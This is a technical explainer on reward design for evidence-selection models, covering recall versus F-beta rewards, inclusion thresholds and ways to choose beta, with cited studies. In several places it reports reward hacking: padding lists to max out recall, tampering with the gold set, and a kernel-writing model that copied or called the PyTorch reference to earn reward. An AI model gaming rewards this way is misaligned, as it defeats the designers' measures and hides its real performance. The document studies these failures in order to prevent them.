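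If a model starts writing long outputs that score well, a designer can read some of them to find out whether the problem is in the formula or the judge. If the gold items are there, surrounded by padding, the judge is working and the formula needs a penalty for extra items. If the judge has given credit for items that aren't there, changing the formula won't fix that.

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, such as by editing the gold set file. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking, though they consider the boundary blurry because a reward could in principle penalize tampering. A precision term doesn't prevent tampering, because a model that can rewrite the gold set can give itself perfect precision as well as perfect recall. The defense is to keep the gold set and the grading program out of the model's reach.

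Wahi points out that reward hacking can also happen without training, when a system generates several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. If that score is recall, the system will tend to keep the longest lists.

### Why shortcuts spread during training

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write fast GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Each task came with a reference version in PyTorch, a standard programming library. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one earned nothing. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference instead of writing a kernel.

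A copy runs at about the same speed as the original, so it would score about 1.3. A kernel the model wrote itself scores only 0.8 if it works but runs at half the speed, and most of the small model's own kernels presumably didn't work at all. Baronio and colleagues explain that the copies were probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and that GRPO reinforced them disproportionately. In a group of 16 outputs, a single success gets an advantage of about +3.87, whereas each success would get +1 if half the group had succeeded with equal scores.

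The same thing can happen with a recall reward early in training, when the few outputs that score well are mostly long lists. But the chemistry run shows that shortcuts can also spread when honest attempts succeed. The untrained model already made 86% of the gold calls, judged by tool name alone. Making more calls still raised its reward, because the extra calls matched some of the remaining gold calls and carried no penalty.

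Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which helped but didn't end the hacking. On tasks that required a kernel combining several operations, the stronger model combined only the simple ones and left the slow ones, the ones worth speeding up, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of zero to any output that used PyTorch's functional operators.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, on the other hand, argues that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. Both views can be right if they concern different shortcuts. Listing more items takes no skill, so models that are bad at the task are the most likely to do it. A stronger model has less need to, but it is also better at finding flaws in the reward that a weaker model would miss.

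### What a precision term leaves open

Dariani and colleagues write that a single precision term is enough to prevent excessive tool calls. Their results support this for that shortcut, but the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to F1 as well as to recall. Unless F1 ranks policies exactly as the designer would, it ranks some of them in the opposite order.

Suppose answering a question requires all four gold passages. Selecting three of them and nothing else gives an F1 of 2 × 3 / (3 + 4), or about 0.86. Selecting all four plus two irrelevant passages gives 2 × 4 / (6 + 4), or 0.8. Training on F1 would favor the selection that can't answer the question.

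The chemistry study may contain a mild case of the same problem. After the warm-up, Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.5% of the questions correctly. Further training with F1 as the reward raised its tool F1 from 94.75% to 95.93%, but its share of correct answers fell to 64%. If the warmed-up model is the base policy, this counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The drop is 11 questions out of 200 and could be chance, and the two Qwen models improved on both measures. But such a drop is possible because the reward depends only on the tool calls, not on the final answer.

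A model rewarded on F1 can also learn new kinds of padding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, long training with an F1 reward led the model to repeat identical critiques.

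## How the F-beta score makes selecting everything a poor choice

The F1 reward that kept the chemistry model's tool calls close to the gold average is one of the F-beta scores. Each combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1, and the parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision. A model that selects everything scores badly unless β is large or much of the pool is gold.

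### Two forms of the formula

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean of precision, P, and recall, R. A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the numbers and then takes the reciprocal of the result:

1 / F = (1 / (1 + β²)) × (1 / P) + (β² / (1 + β²)) × (1 / R)

The F1 score (β = 1) weights precision and recall equally, at 0.5 each. The F2 score (β = 2) weights precision at 0.2 and recall at 0.8.

Let h be the number of hits, meaning gold items that the model selected. Substituting h / |Z| for precision and h / |G| for recall gives

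F = (1 + β²) × h / (β² × |G| + |Z|)

In this form, every item the model adds increases |Z|, and so the denominator, by 1. If the item is irrelevant, the numerator stays the same and the score falls. If the item is gold, the numerator grows by 1 + β², which always outweighs the larger denominator because the score can't be above 1.

The score reaches 1 only when the selection and the gold set are identical. In the example with 50 passages, about 70 trillion selections have a recall of 1, but only Exact has an F-beta of 1.

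The harmonic mean is undefined when there are no hits, while the version with counts gives zero, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. With the counts version, an empty selection therefore gets a reward of zero as long as the gold set contains at least one item. If the gold set is empty too, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Selecting nothing is then the right response, so the designer would probably want to set its reward to 1 by hand.

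### The four policies under F1 and F2

| Policy | Selected | Hits | Recall | F1 | F2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.303 |
| Careful | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.714 |
| One safe pick | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Exact | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Everything has an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 50), or 0.148. Careful scores far higher on both F1 and F2, although its recall is lower. One safe pick beats Everything on F1 but narrowly loses to it on F2.

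Replacing recall with F-beta as the reward also changes training. Suppose a GRPO group again contains one output from each policy. With recall as the reward, Everything and Exact both had an advantage of +0.82. With F1, the advantages are about −1.28 for Everything, +0.36 for Careful, −0.49 for One safe pick and +1.41 for Exact. The sum that estimates the push toward longer lists falls from about +42 under recall to about −57 under F1 and about −39 under F2, so this group now pushes the model toward shorter lists.

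A model that already selects long lists can also recover. Suppose the outputs in a group select 46, 48 and 50 passages, and all of them include the four gold ones. Their recall is the same, so a recall reward gives no signal, but their F1 scores are 0.160, 0.154 and 0.148. These differences are small, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the shortest list still gets a large positive advantage. Only a model that selects all 50 passages every time gets no signal from F1.

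### Where the score comes from and what beta means

The formula goes back to "Evaluation", a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979) that builds on a 1974 paper. The chapter starts by defining the mismatch between the retrieved and relevant sets as the number of documents in exactly one set, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. Careful misses one gold passage and adds two irrelevant ones, so its mismatch is 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.333. Subtracting this from 1 gives its F1 score, 0.667.

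Van Rijsbergen then looks for a more general measure, using the mathematical theory of measurement. It rests on assumptions about what users want. If higher precision is better at one level of recall, it should be better at every level, and the same goes for recall. There should also be diminishing returns: a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. Finally, users may differ in how much they care about each. The measure that the chapter arrives at is

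E = 1 − 1 / (α / P + (1 − α) / R), where α = 1 / (1 + β²)

Lower values of E are better, and F-beta is 1 − E. Van Rijsbergen acknowledges that the theory doesn't lead to a single measure, and that no pair of precision and recall values is better than another in an absolute sense. A designer who picks F-beta as a reward therefore adopts a particular model of the user.

In that model, β has an exact meaning. It is the ratio of recall to precision at which a small increase in either one has the same effect on the score. The two slopes are

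slope of F in P = (1 + β²) × R² / (β²P + R)²

slope of F in R = (1 + β²) × β²P² / (β²P + R)²

Equal small gains in precision (P) and recall (R) raise the F-beta score by the same amount when R = βP. With β = 2, for instance, this happens when recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.4.

The 1979 text inverts this ratio, giving P / R = β, and Sakai's lecture notes on evaluating search, *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, repeat the error in a footnote. *Reformulating van Rijsbergen's Fβ metric for weighted binary cross-entropy* (Ramdhani, 2022) gives the correct version. For β = 2, the inverted ratio would make a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4 a balance point, where an increase in recall is actually worth 16 times as much as the same increase in precision.

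The organizers of MUC-4, a 1992 evaluation of programs that extracted facts about terrorist incidents from messages, adopted the F-beta score because recall and precision alone made the programs hard to rank. Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* uses the looser and more common reading of β, in which β = 2 makes recall twice as important as precision. But when recall and precision are equal, a small increase in recall raises the score β² times as much as the same increase in precision, or four times as much when β = 2. If both start at 0.6, raising recall to 0.65 increases F2 by 0.039, while raising precision to 0.65 increases it by only 0.009. A designer who takes "twice as important" literally will create a reward that tolerates more irrelevant selections than intended.

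In MUC-4, a program could improve its recall by filling in more database slots, so the organizers separately measured "overgeneration", the share of the program's entries that were spurious.

### Selecting everything from larger and smaller pools

The score of Everything depends only on β and the base rate, π. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) gives a convenient form of F-beta for seeing this:

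F = (1 + β²) × recall / (β² + share of the pool selected / π)

For Everything, recall and the share selected are both 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by π then gives

F of Everything = (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π)

| Gold passages | Pool | π | F1 of Everything | F2 of Everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 500 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.148 | 0.303 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
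| 45 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.978 |

When gold items are rare, Everything's score is roughly (1 + β²)π, so making the pool ten times larger makes the score almost ten times smaller, without the designer having to adjust a penalty. When half the pool is gold, however, Everything gets 0.833 on F2, more than Careful gets in the original example. F-beta therefore does little to discourage selecting everything from a small pool that a search engine has already filtered well, though doing so is also less harmful there.

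A low score discourages a policy only if the model can do better. For a model that can't tell the passages apart, selecting everything is still the best choice. Lipton and colleagues calculate the expected F1 of picking c items at random as 2cπ / (|G| + c), which always rises with c. In the example, it is 0.089 for 5 passages, 0.133 for 20 and 0.148 for all 50. F1 may therefore still push an untrained model toward longer lists, although going from 5 passages to 50 adds only 0.06 to expected F1, compared with 0.9 to expected recall.

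A model needs little skill to score higher than it would by selecting everything. If it selects four passages and only one is relevant, its F1 is 0.25, which already beats selecting everything. On F2 it needs two relevant passages out of four, because one scores 0.25 and selecting everything scores 0.303.

Very large pools create a different problem, because recall hardly affects F-beta in them. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) shows that for any fixed β, F-beta ranks classifiers almost exactly as precision does when the base rate approaches zero. If gold items are very rare, even a small rate of false alarms makes the selection many times larger than the gold set. In the count form of F-beta, the term β²|G| is then negligible next to |Z|, so the score is close to precision times a constant.

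Suppose the pool has 50,000 passages, 4 of them gold. One policy selects all four along with 500 irrelevant passages. Another selects two along with 240 irrelevant ones. F2 is supposed to emphasize recall, yet it is 0.0385 for the first policy and slightly higher, 0.0388, for the second, which misses half the evidence. This problem goes away once the selections are about as short as the gold set, which is one more reason to have a search program narrow a very large collection first and to apply F-beta to what remains.

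### Why the mean is harmonic

The arithmetic mean of precision and recall barely penalizes Everything. In the example, Everything would score (1 + 0.08) / 2, or 0.54, and it would never score less than 0.5, however large the pool is. *Evaluation in information retrieval* makes this argument with a collection in which 1 document in 10,000 is relevant. Returning every document gives an arithmetic mean of about 50% and a harmonic mean of 0.02%.

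When the reward is the arithmetic mean of precision and recall, selecting everything guarantees at least 0.5, which can exceed what a model scores early in training. If a model picks four of 50 passages and finds two of the four gold ones, its precision and recall are both 0.5, and so is their mean. Selecting all 50 passages would raise the mean to 0.54. Under F1, the model's four picks still score 0.5, but selecting all 50 scores only 0.148.

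Putting more weight on recall makes the arithmetic mean worse at penalizing a model that selects everything. With F2's weights, 0.8 for recall and 0.2 for precision, the arithmetic mean is 0.816 for Everything and 0.72 for Careful, even though Careful found three of the four gold passages with only two irrelevant ones. F2 applies the same weights in a harmonic mean, which ranks Careful higher, at 0.714 compared with 0.303 for Everything.

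High recall can't make up for very low precision in a harmonic mean. When there are any hits, the F-beta score is always below (1 + β²) times precision, as dropping β²|G| from its denominator shows. With a precision of 0.08, F1 can't reach 0.16 and F2 can't reach 0.4, whatever the recall. The arithmetic mean has no such limit, because a given gain in recall adds the same amount however low precision is. That conflicts with the diminishing returns that van Rijsbergen assumed, and in the 1979 chapter he cites the plain sum of precision and recall as an example of an ad hoc measure without a rational justification.

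The harmonic mean also favors balance between recall and precision. Chinchor compares a system that has 50% recall and 50% precision with one that has 20% recall and 80% precision. The arithmetic mean is 50% for both systems, but F1 is 50% for the first and 32% for the second.

A geometric mean, the square root of precision times recall, would also remove the guaranteed 0.5. It gives Everything 0.28 in a pool of 50 and 0.09 in a pool of 500, a slower fall than F1's. Piérard and colleagues offer a more theoretical reason for preferring F-beta. They found that it satisfies a set of axioms for ranking classifiers by performance for every β, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall don't. They also prove that as β rises from zero, the ranking changes from precision's to recall's without any unnecessary swaps. These results concern rankings of finished classifiers, so for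 a training reward, the size of the score each measure gives Everything is a more direct reason to choose F-beta.

### Training a model with F2 on long documents

Chen and colleagues used F2 to train the document-reading models described earlier. They chose β = 2 because missing a single essential passage can ruin an answer. Their dataset has 46,000 questions, each about a different document from a collection of books, scientific papers and computer code. Before training each model, they removed the questions it could already answer well.

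The model lists its passages before it answers, and a program checks the list against the gold set. Whatever it lists, the model still has the whole document in its input when it writes the answer, so listing all 64 passages would add little work beyond writing 64 numbers. The precision in F2 is the only part of the reward that directly penalizes listing them all.

The reward for the selection is

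η × F + (1 − η) × answer × F

where F is the F2 score, "answer" is the reward for the final answer, and η is a number between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.1. The total reward is this plus the answer reward itself. If the answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer earns 1 + F and a wrong one earns 0.1 × F. In the example with 50 passages, Everything followed by a right answer would earn 1.30, and Exact followed by a right answer would earn 2.

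They compared this with GRPO on the answer reward alone and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked answers. All three methods used the same data. RULER-QA is a synthetic test whose questions require combining several facts from a long text. The scores are average accuracy, in percent, at lengths of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Answer reward only | Answer and F2 |
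| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.77 | 64.70 | 67.80 | 80.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 65.00 | 64.47 | 66.90 | 78.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 75.20 | 72.23 | 73.17 | 88.90 |

For the largest model, training on answers alone lowered the score by about 2 points, while adding the F2 term raised it by nearly 14. The F2 term's advantage over answer-only training was 9 points at 32,000 tokens and 19 at 128,000, which is twice the length of the longest training documents. Gains were smaller on some other tests, such as LongReason, a multiple-choice reasoning test on which LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 53.23 with the F2 term and 49.62 without it.

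Chen and colleagues also varied η, which determines how much a good selection is worth when the answer is wrong. The table gives the total reward in the 50-passage example:

| Selection | Right answer, any η | Wrong answer, η = 0 | Wrong answer, η = 0.1 | Wrong answer, η = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Careful | 1.71 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Everything | 1.30 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

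Accuracy on LongBench v2 was highest at η = 0.1. The paper explains that with η = 0 the signal is too sparse early in training, and that with η = 1 selecting well becomes a separate goal from answering correctly.

GRPO's scaling helps explain why such a small η is enough. If every answer in a group is wrong, each reward is η × F, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels η. The model therefore learns as much about selection from that group when η is 0.1 as when it is 1, but learns nothing when η is 0. If every answer is right, η has no effect. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a small η keeps the reward for a wrong answer with a perfect selection far below the reward for a right answer.

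Another run trained Qwen2.5-7B-1M with a reward for selection alone. The model became very good at finding the gold passages, and its LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first, which suggests that learning to find evidence helps with answering. The score later fell, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a reward for reasoning correctly from the evidence.

The paper argues for the precision term but doesn't test it, because none of its runs replaced F2 with recall. Its gains over answer-only training could in principle have come from the recall component. The closest it comes to a test is a comparison of several values of β, in which 2 did best. The chemistry study is still the best evidence that directly compares rewards with and without precision.

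## Choosing beta, and what the policy should include when unsure

Selecting an item raises the expected score only if the item's probability of being gold is above a cut-off that depends on β. This cut-off doesn't appear in the formula for F-beta, but a short calculation gives it.

### The inclusion threshold

Suppose a selection contains h gold items. Let D stand for β²|G| + |Z|, the denominator in the count form of the score, so that F = (1 + β²) × h / D. The model is considering one more item, which has probability q of being gold. Selecting it adds q to the expected number of hits and 1 to D, so the expected score becomes (1 + β²) × (h + q) / (D + 1). This is higher than before if

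q > h / D = F / (1 + β²)

Including an item below the threshold lowers the expected score. The model can use the same threshold to decide which items to drop from a selection it has already made.

Careful has an F1 of 0.667 and an F2 of 0.714. Its threshold is 0.667 / 2, or 0.333, under F1 and 0.714 / 5, or 0.143, under F2. It should therefore add a sixth passage only if the passage's chance of being gold is more than one in three under F1, or one in seven under F2. The threshold is zero under a recall reward and equals the current precision, 0.6, under a precision reward (β = 0).

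The rule also works when the model is unsure about every item, as long as it knows how many gold items there are. The expected number of hits then takes the place of h. Suppose the model gives ten of the 50 passages probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and each of the other 40 a probability of 0.01. These add up to 4, the size of the gold set. The best selection takes the likeliest passages in order and stops when the next one is below the threshold:

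| β | Threshold | Passages selected | Expected recall | Expected precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 3 | 0.575 | 0.767 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 4 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 7 | 0.838 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.360 |

The model has the same information in every row. Once β exceeds about 9.4, the threshold falls below 0.01 and selecting all 50 passages is best.

*LLM-AR* (2025), a paper on combining language models with automated reasoning, shows the same effect in a real system. Without retraining, the researchers reset one trained policy's decision thresholds to maximize F-beta at different values of β. Precision was 30.6% and recall 36% at β = 1, compared with 12.5% and 92% at β = 4, and 100% and 2% at β = 0.125. The F-beta score was higher at β = 4 (66.9%) than at β = 1 (33.1%), but that doesn't make the β = 4 version better, because scores with different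 betas are on different scales.

Lipton and colleagues prove the rule for F1. They assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the items it rates at 30% are gold. The best selection is then every item whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extends the result to every β. That paper defines the score without the factor 1 + β², so its threshold equals the best achievable score. With the factor restored, the threshold is F / (1 + β²), where F is the best achievable score.

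Chzhen also gives an equation for finding the threshold, θ, directly from the probabilities. For a single pool it becomes

β² × |G| × θ = sum of (q_i − θ) over the items with q_i above θ

In the example with β = 1, four passages are above the threshold and their probabilities add up to 2.7. The equation is then 4θ = 2.7 − 4θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.338, the value in the table.

Because F can't exceed 1, the threshold can't exceed 1 / (1 + β²), which is 0.5 for F1 and 0.2 for F2. Under F2, a model should always select a passage with more than a 20% chance of being gold, however good the rest of its selection is.

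Chzhen's theorem concerns the F-beta of the expected counts, whereas training maximizes the expected value of F-beta. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015) explain the difference in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*. For a given selection, the two quantities are equal if the model knows the size of the gold set, because D is then fixed. If the size is uncertain, a hit is worth more when the gold set turns out to be small, so a passage that is likely to be gold only when few others are gold deserves a little more weight than its probability suggests.

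The threshold also depends on the other items in the pool. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being gold. If it is the most likely item, the best selection includes it. If there are also many items with a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the best selection leaves out the 10% item. Under F-beta, a weak model should therefore include more doubtful items than a strong one. For example, the F1 threshold is 10% for a model whose best F1 is 0.2 and 45% for a model whose best F1 is 0.9.

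### When the model can't tell items apart

A model that gives every item the same probability, the base rate π, maximizes its expected F1 by selecting everything, as shown earlier by Lipton and colleagues' formula for random picks.

This result holds for every β above zero. After c random picks, the inclusion threshold is cπ / (β²|G| + c), which is always less than π. Every remaining item has probability π, so adding it always raises the expected score.

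No choice of β removes this incentive, but a small β makes it much weaker. In the example with 50 passages, 4 of them gold, the expected scores are:

| β | Five random picks | All 50 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0.089 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.596 |

Lipton and colleagues describe how this can happen in a system that labels medical articles with any of 26,853 subject headings. If the system has lost the information that identifies a rare heading, maximizing the average F1 across headings leads it to assign that heading often.

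A model can gain from being selective even if it knows only a little about which passages are relevant. When it selects everything, the threshold is π / (1 + β²π), which is 0.074 under F1 and 0.061 under F2, just below the base rate of 0.08. The model should drop any passage it can recognize as less likely to be relevant than that. Suppose it can only split the pool into 25 passages with a 12% chance each and 25 with a 4% chance. Selecting only the likelier half raises expected F1 from 0.148 to 0.207 and expected F2 from 0.303 to 0.366. With β = 4, however, selecting that half scores 0.573 and selecting everything scores 0.596, so this model would still do best by selecting everything.

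Early in training, then, even an F-beta reward may lengthen a model's lists. If the model learns to recognize some gold items, its threshold for including an item rises and the reward favors shorter lists again. But the lists may grow faster than the model learns, until every output selects the whole pool and the training signal disappears.

The chemistry run doesn't test this case, because its model could already distinguish useful tools from useless ones. The untrained Qwen model had an F1 of about 0.86, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.43, so speculative calls would have lowered its expected reward from the first step. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which made many unneeded calls, had an F1 of 0.51 and a threshold of about 0.26.

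A warm-up on worked solutions may help a model that starts with less skill. Before any reinforcement learning, the warm-up Dariani and colleagues used raised Llama's precision by 58 points, to 94.90%, and its recall by 10 points, to 94.59%. It also helped Qwen3-4B, a smaller model whose problem was that it missed calls. Training on F1 alone raised that model's recall only from 73.77% to 77.27%, while the warm-up alone raised it to 93.48%.

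### How a large beta brings the shortcut back

As β grows, F-beta approaches recall, so at some point Everything must overtake any selection that misses a gold item. For Careful, the two scores are equal when

4 / (4β² + 50) = 3 / (4β² + 5)

The solution is β² = 32.5, so Everything scores higher once β exceeds about 5.7. At that threshold, the harmonic mean gives recall 97% of the weight and precision 3%.

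The β above which Everything scores higher depends on the selection it is compared with. One safe pick, which misses three gold passages, scores lower than Everything once β exceeds about 1.96. Exact never scores lower than Everything, because it misses no gold passages.

The size of the pool matters even more. With 500 passages instead of 50, Everything scores higher than Careful only when β exceeds about 19. With ten passages, the threshold is about 1.6, so Everything has the higher F2, at 0.769 compared with 0.714. A β that works on long documents can therefore fail on short ones in the same training set.

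### Values that researchers have used

Chen and colleagues tried several values of β when training Qwen2.5-7B-1M and LLaMA-3.1-8B to find passages in long documents. Accuracy on LongBench v2 was highest at β = 2. They explain that a lower β makes the model select too few passages and miss ones it needs, while a higher β makes it retrieve irrelevant passages that complicate its reasoning. The first explanation follows from the inclusion threshold, but the second is less obvious because the model has the whole document in its input whatever it lists. Irrelevant passages on the list can lower accuracy only if the model relies on them when it writes the answer.

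*Eat Your Precision* favors a lower value. Ryu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions with a reward called FORK, an F-beta score for written answers. Recall is the weighted share of a rubric's points that the answer covers, and precision is the share of its sentences that a grader model considers both necessary and correct. They compared three betas with a plain average of precision and recall:

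| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 26.3 |
| Plain average | 26.2 | 55.3 | 32.8 |
| β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 37.5 |
| β = 1.25 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 38.6 |
| β = 2 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 36.7 |

Raising β from 1 to 1.25 lowered precision by about 4 points and raised recall by about 3. Raising it to 2 lowered precision by another 5 points without improving recall, probably because the model had little recall left to gain. When the researchers trained it on rubric coverage alone, its recall reached only 35.7%, about the same as with β = 1.25.

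The choice between β = 1 and β = 1.25 is less clear. In a separate test, a judge model compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's. On questions like those used in training, it preferred the trained model's answer 89.3% of the time with β = 1.25 and 84.8% with β = 1. On HealthBench, another set of medical questions, β = 1 did better, at 88.6% compared with 84.6% for β = 1.25. The researchers leave finding the best value to future work.

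The plain average produced the highest precision and the lowest recall of the four rewards. This seems odd at first, because the average gives at least 0.5 to a policy that selects everything, so it might be expected to favor recall.

That guaranteed 0.5 depends on reaching a recall of 1, which a model choosing from a numbered list can do by listing every number, but a model writing an answer can't cover every point in the rubric just by writing more. In that setting, the plain average of coverage and precision didn't reward padding. Training on coverage alone cut precision to 25.5%, which brought the average to 30.6%, lower than the untrained model's 34.6%.

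The untrained model's precision was about twice its recall. A point of precision and a point of recall count equally in the plain average, but under F-beta a small gain in recall is worth β² × (P / R)² times as much as the same gain in precision. At the untrained model's scores, that is about 4 times as much for β = 1, 7 times for β = 1.25 and 17 times for β = 2. With the plain average, the model could raise its reward by improving whichever was easier, and leaving out a doubtful sentence is presumably easier than working out which medical point is missing. Ryu and colleagues report that higher precision made up for lower recall during training.

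The model trained on the plain average of precision and recall scored 40.8% on that average, lower than the 42.9% scored by the model trained on F1. This suggests that it settled on a cautious style early and never found the better combination, although the final test used a different grader from the one used in training.

The two studies probably favor different values of β because their mistakes have different consequences. In the long-document task, one missing passage can make a question unanswerable, while an extra passage only adds a number to a list. In the medical task, an answer that omits one point may still be useful, while an extra sentence takes time to read and may be false. The studies also measure success differently. Chen and colleagues measure whether the final answer is right, while the comparison of FORK rewards uses recall, precision and F1, and F1 favors a β near 1.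 The use of F1 can't fully explain the result for β = 2, though, because β = 2 was no better than β = 1.25 on recall and clearly worse on precision.

Two companies have chosen betas on opposite sides of 1 for similar jobs. Chroma (2026) trained Context-1, a search model that passes documents to a larger model, which writes the answer. The reward initially weighted recall 16 times as heavily as precision, and later 4 times. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* (2026) identifies the reward as an F-beta score, so these weights would correspond to β = 4 and β = 2. Chroma argues that the larger model can ignore an irrelevant document but can't recover one that the search never returned.

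*Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes models that find relevant files and lines of code for a coding agent. Pan and colleagues use a weighted F1 with β = 0.5. They found that irrelevant code harmed the agent more than missing code, which the agent could usually find with a few more searches. The main difference from Chroma is the assumption about which errors the next model can correct. Chroma assumes that the next model can filter out irrelevant text but can't search for missing text, while Pan and colleagues assume that it can search but will be misled by irrelevant text.

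Chroma's high initial weight on recall is also meant to encourage broad exploration early in training. But a large β would be riskiest at this stage for a model that can't tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Context-1 had some protection because it first learned from the search records of stronger models and could keep only a limited amount of text in its context.

Other parts of the reward can have the same effect as a larger β. *A²Search* (2025) trained a model on questions that may have several valid answers, with a reward of roughly (1 − α) + α × F1. The model presumably receives the constant part only when at least one answer is correct, since adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change its behavior. With α = 0.2, a response with one correct answer earns at least 0.8 no matter how many wrong answers it includes, and the number of answers the model gave per question rose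 quickly. With α = 0.8, the model tended to give a single answer, partly because more than half of the training questions had only one. *A²Search* found the best balance at α = 0.4.

### Setting beta from the costs of a miss and an extra item

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues prove that maximizing F-beta is equivalent to minimizing the total cost of mistakes, provided misses and extra items are each assigned the right cost. Those costs depend on the best achievable F-beta, which isn't known in advance, so their method tries several and keeps the classifier with the highest F-beta. A designer who already knows the costs can work backward from them to find beta.

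Let r be the cost of missing a gold item divided by the cost of including an irrelevant one. Selecting an item with probability q of being gold lowers the expected cost if q × r is greater than 1 − q, or in other words if q > 1 / (1 + r). Setting this equal to the inclusion threshold, h / (β²|G| + |Z|), gives

β² = (h × (1 + r) − |Z|) / |G|

For Exact, this simplifies to β² = r. For a less accurate selection, the same β implies a higher relative cost for a miss:

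| β | r implied for Exact | r implied for Careful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 22 |

F1 therefore penalizes a miss and an extra passage equally only when the model is nearly perfect. At Careful's level, a miss lowers F1 twice as much as an extra passage does.

A designer can set β as follows:

1. Estimate r, taking into account whether a later stage can recover a missing item or ignore an extra one. If a missed passage costs a reader 30 minutes of further research and an extra passage costs 3 minutes of reading, r is 10.
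2. Run a short pilot and look at how many items the model typically selects and how many are gold. If its selections resemble Careful, β² is (3 × 11 − 5) / 4 = 7, so β is about 2.6.
3. Calculate the score of Everything at this β, especially for the smallest pools and those with the highest base rates. In a pool of 50 it scores 0.41, well below Careful's 0.73. In a pool of ten it scores 0.84 and wins.
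4. Where Everything wins, compare the actual costs. With ten passages, Everything wastes 18 minutes on six extra passages, while Careful costs 36 minutes for one miss and two extras. Selecting everything is then the right choice, not a shortcut. If the costs say otherwise, lower β or leave those pools out of training.
5. Train with the calculated β and with a value on either side, then compare the models on something other than their rewards, such as the accuracy of the final answers.

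The formula can give a negative β² if the pilot model is weak and misses do little harm. No β then gives the right trade-off between misses and wrong inclusions, because the inclusion threshold can't exceed the selection's current precision. Even a precision reward would lead the model to include items that are expected to do more harm than good.

The calculation also assumes every miss does the same harm. If a question needs all four gold passages, missing one ruins the answer and missing a second does no further harm, so r has to be an average over the selections the model makes.

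The β that matches a given r rises as the model improves. With r = 10, it goes from about 2.6 for Careful to 3.2 for Exact. Chroma's schedule instead lowered β over training, because it was meant to encourage exploration first and selectivity later, not to keep the relative penalty for a miss constant.

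## Measuring precision when the output is free text

A written answer has no numbered items, so the designer has to decide what counts as an item and what makes one worth including.

### A rubric reward is recall over points

Designers often score open-ended answers with a rubric, or checklist. Each point has a weight, and a grader, usually another language model, marks it as met or not met. The standard reward is the weighted share of points met:

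reward = total weight of the points met / total weight of all the points

If a rubric's points have equal weights, the share of them that an answer meets is its recall. The rubric is the gold set, and the pool the model selects from is everything it could write. An extra sentence may meet another point and seldom undoes one already met, so the free-text version of selecting everything is to keep writing until the length limit.

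Some rubrics also contain points about what to leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 points from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. Points for including something, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy, carried 90.2% of the weight. Points for avoiding something, such as medical errors, carried 8.6%. An extra sentence can lose a point of the second kind, so the reward isn't strictly for coverage, but adding text can usually gain far more than it can lose. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric's writer can easily list facts to include, but not all the ways an answer could be misleading, bloated or off topic.

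### Answers that became more complete and worse overall

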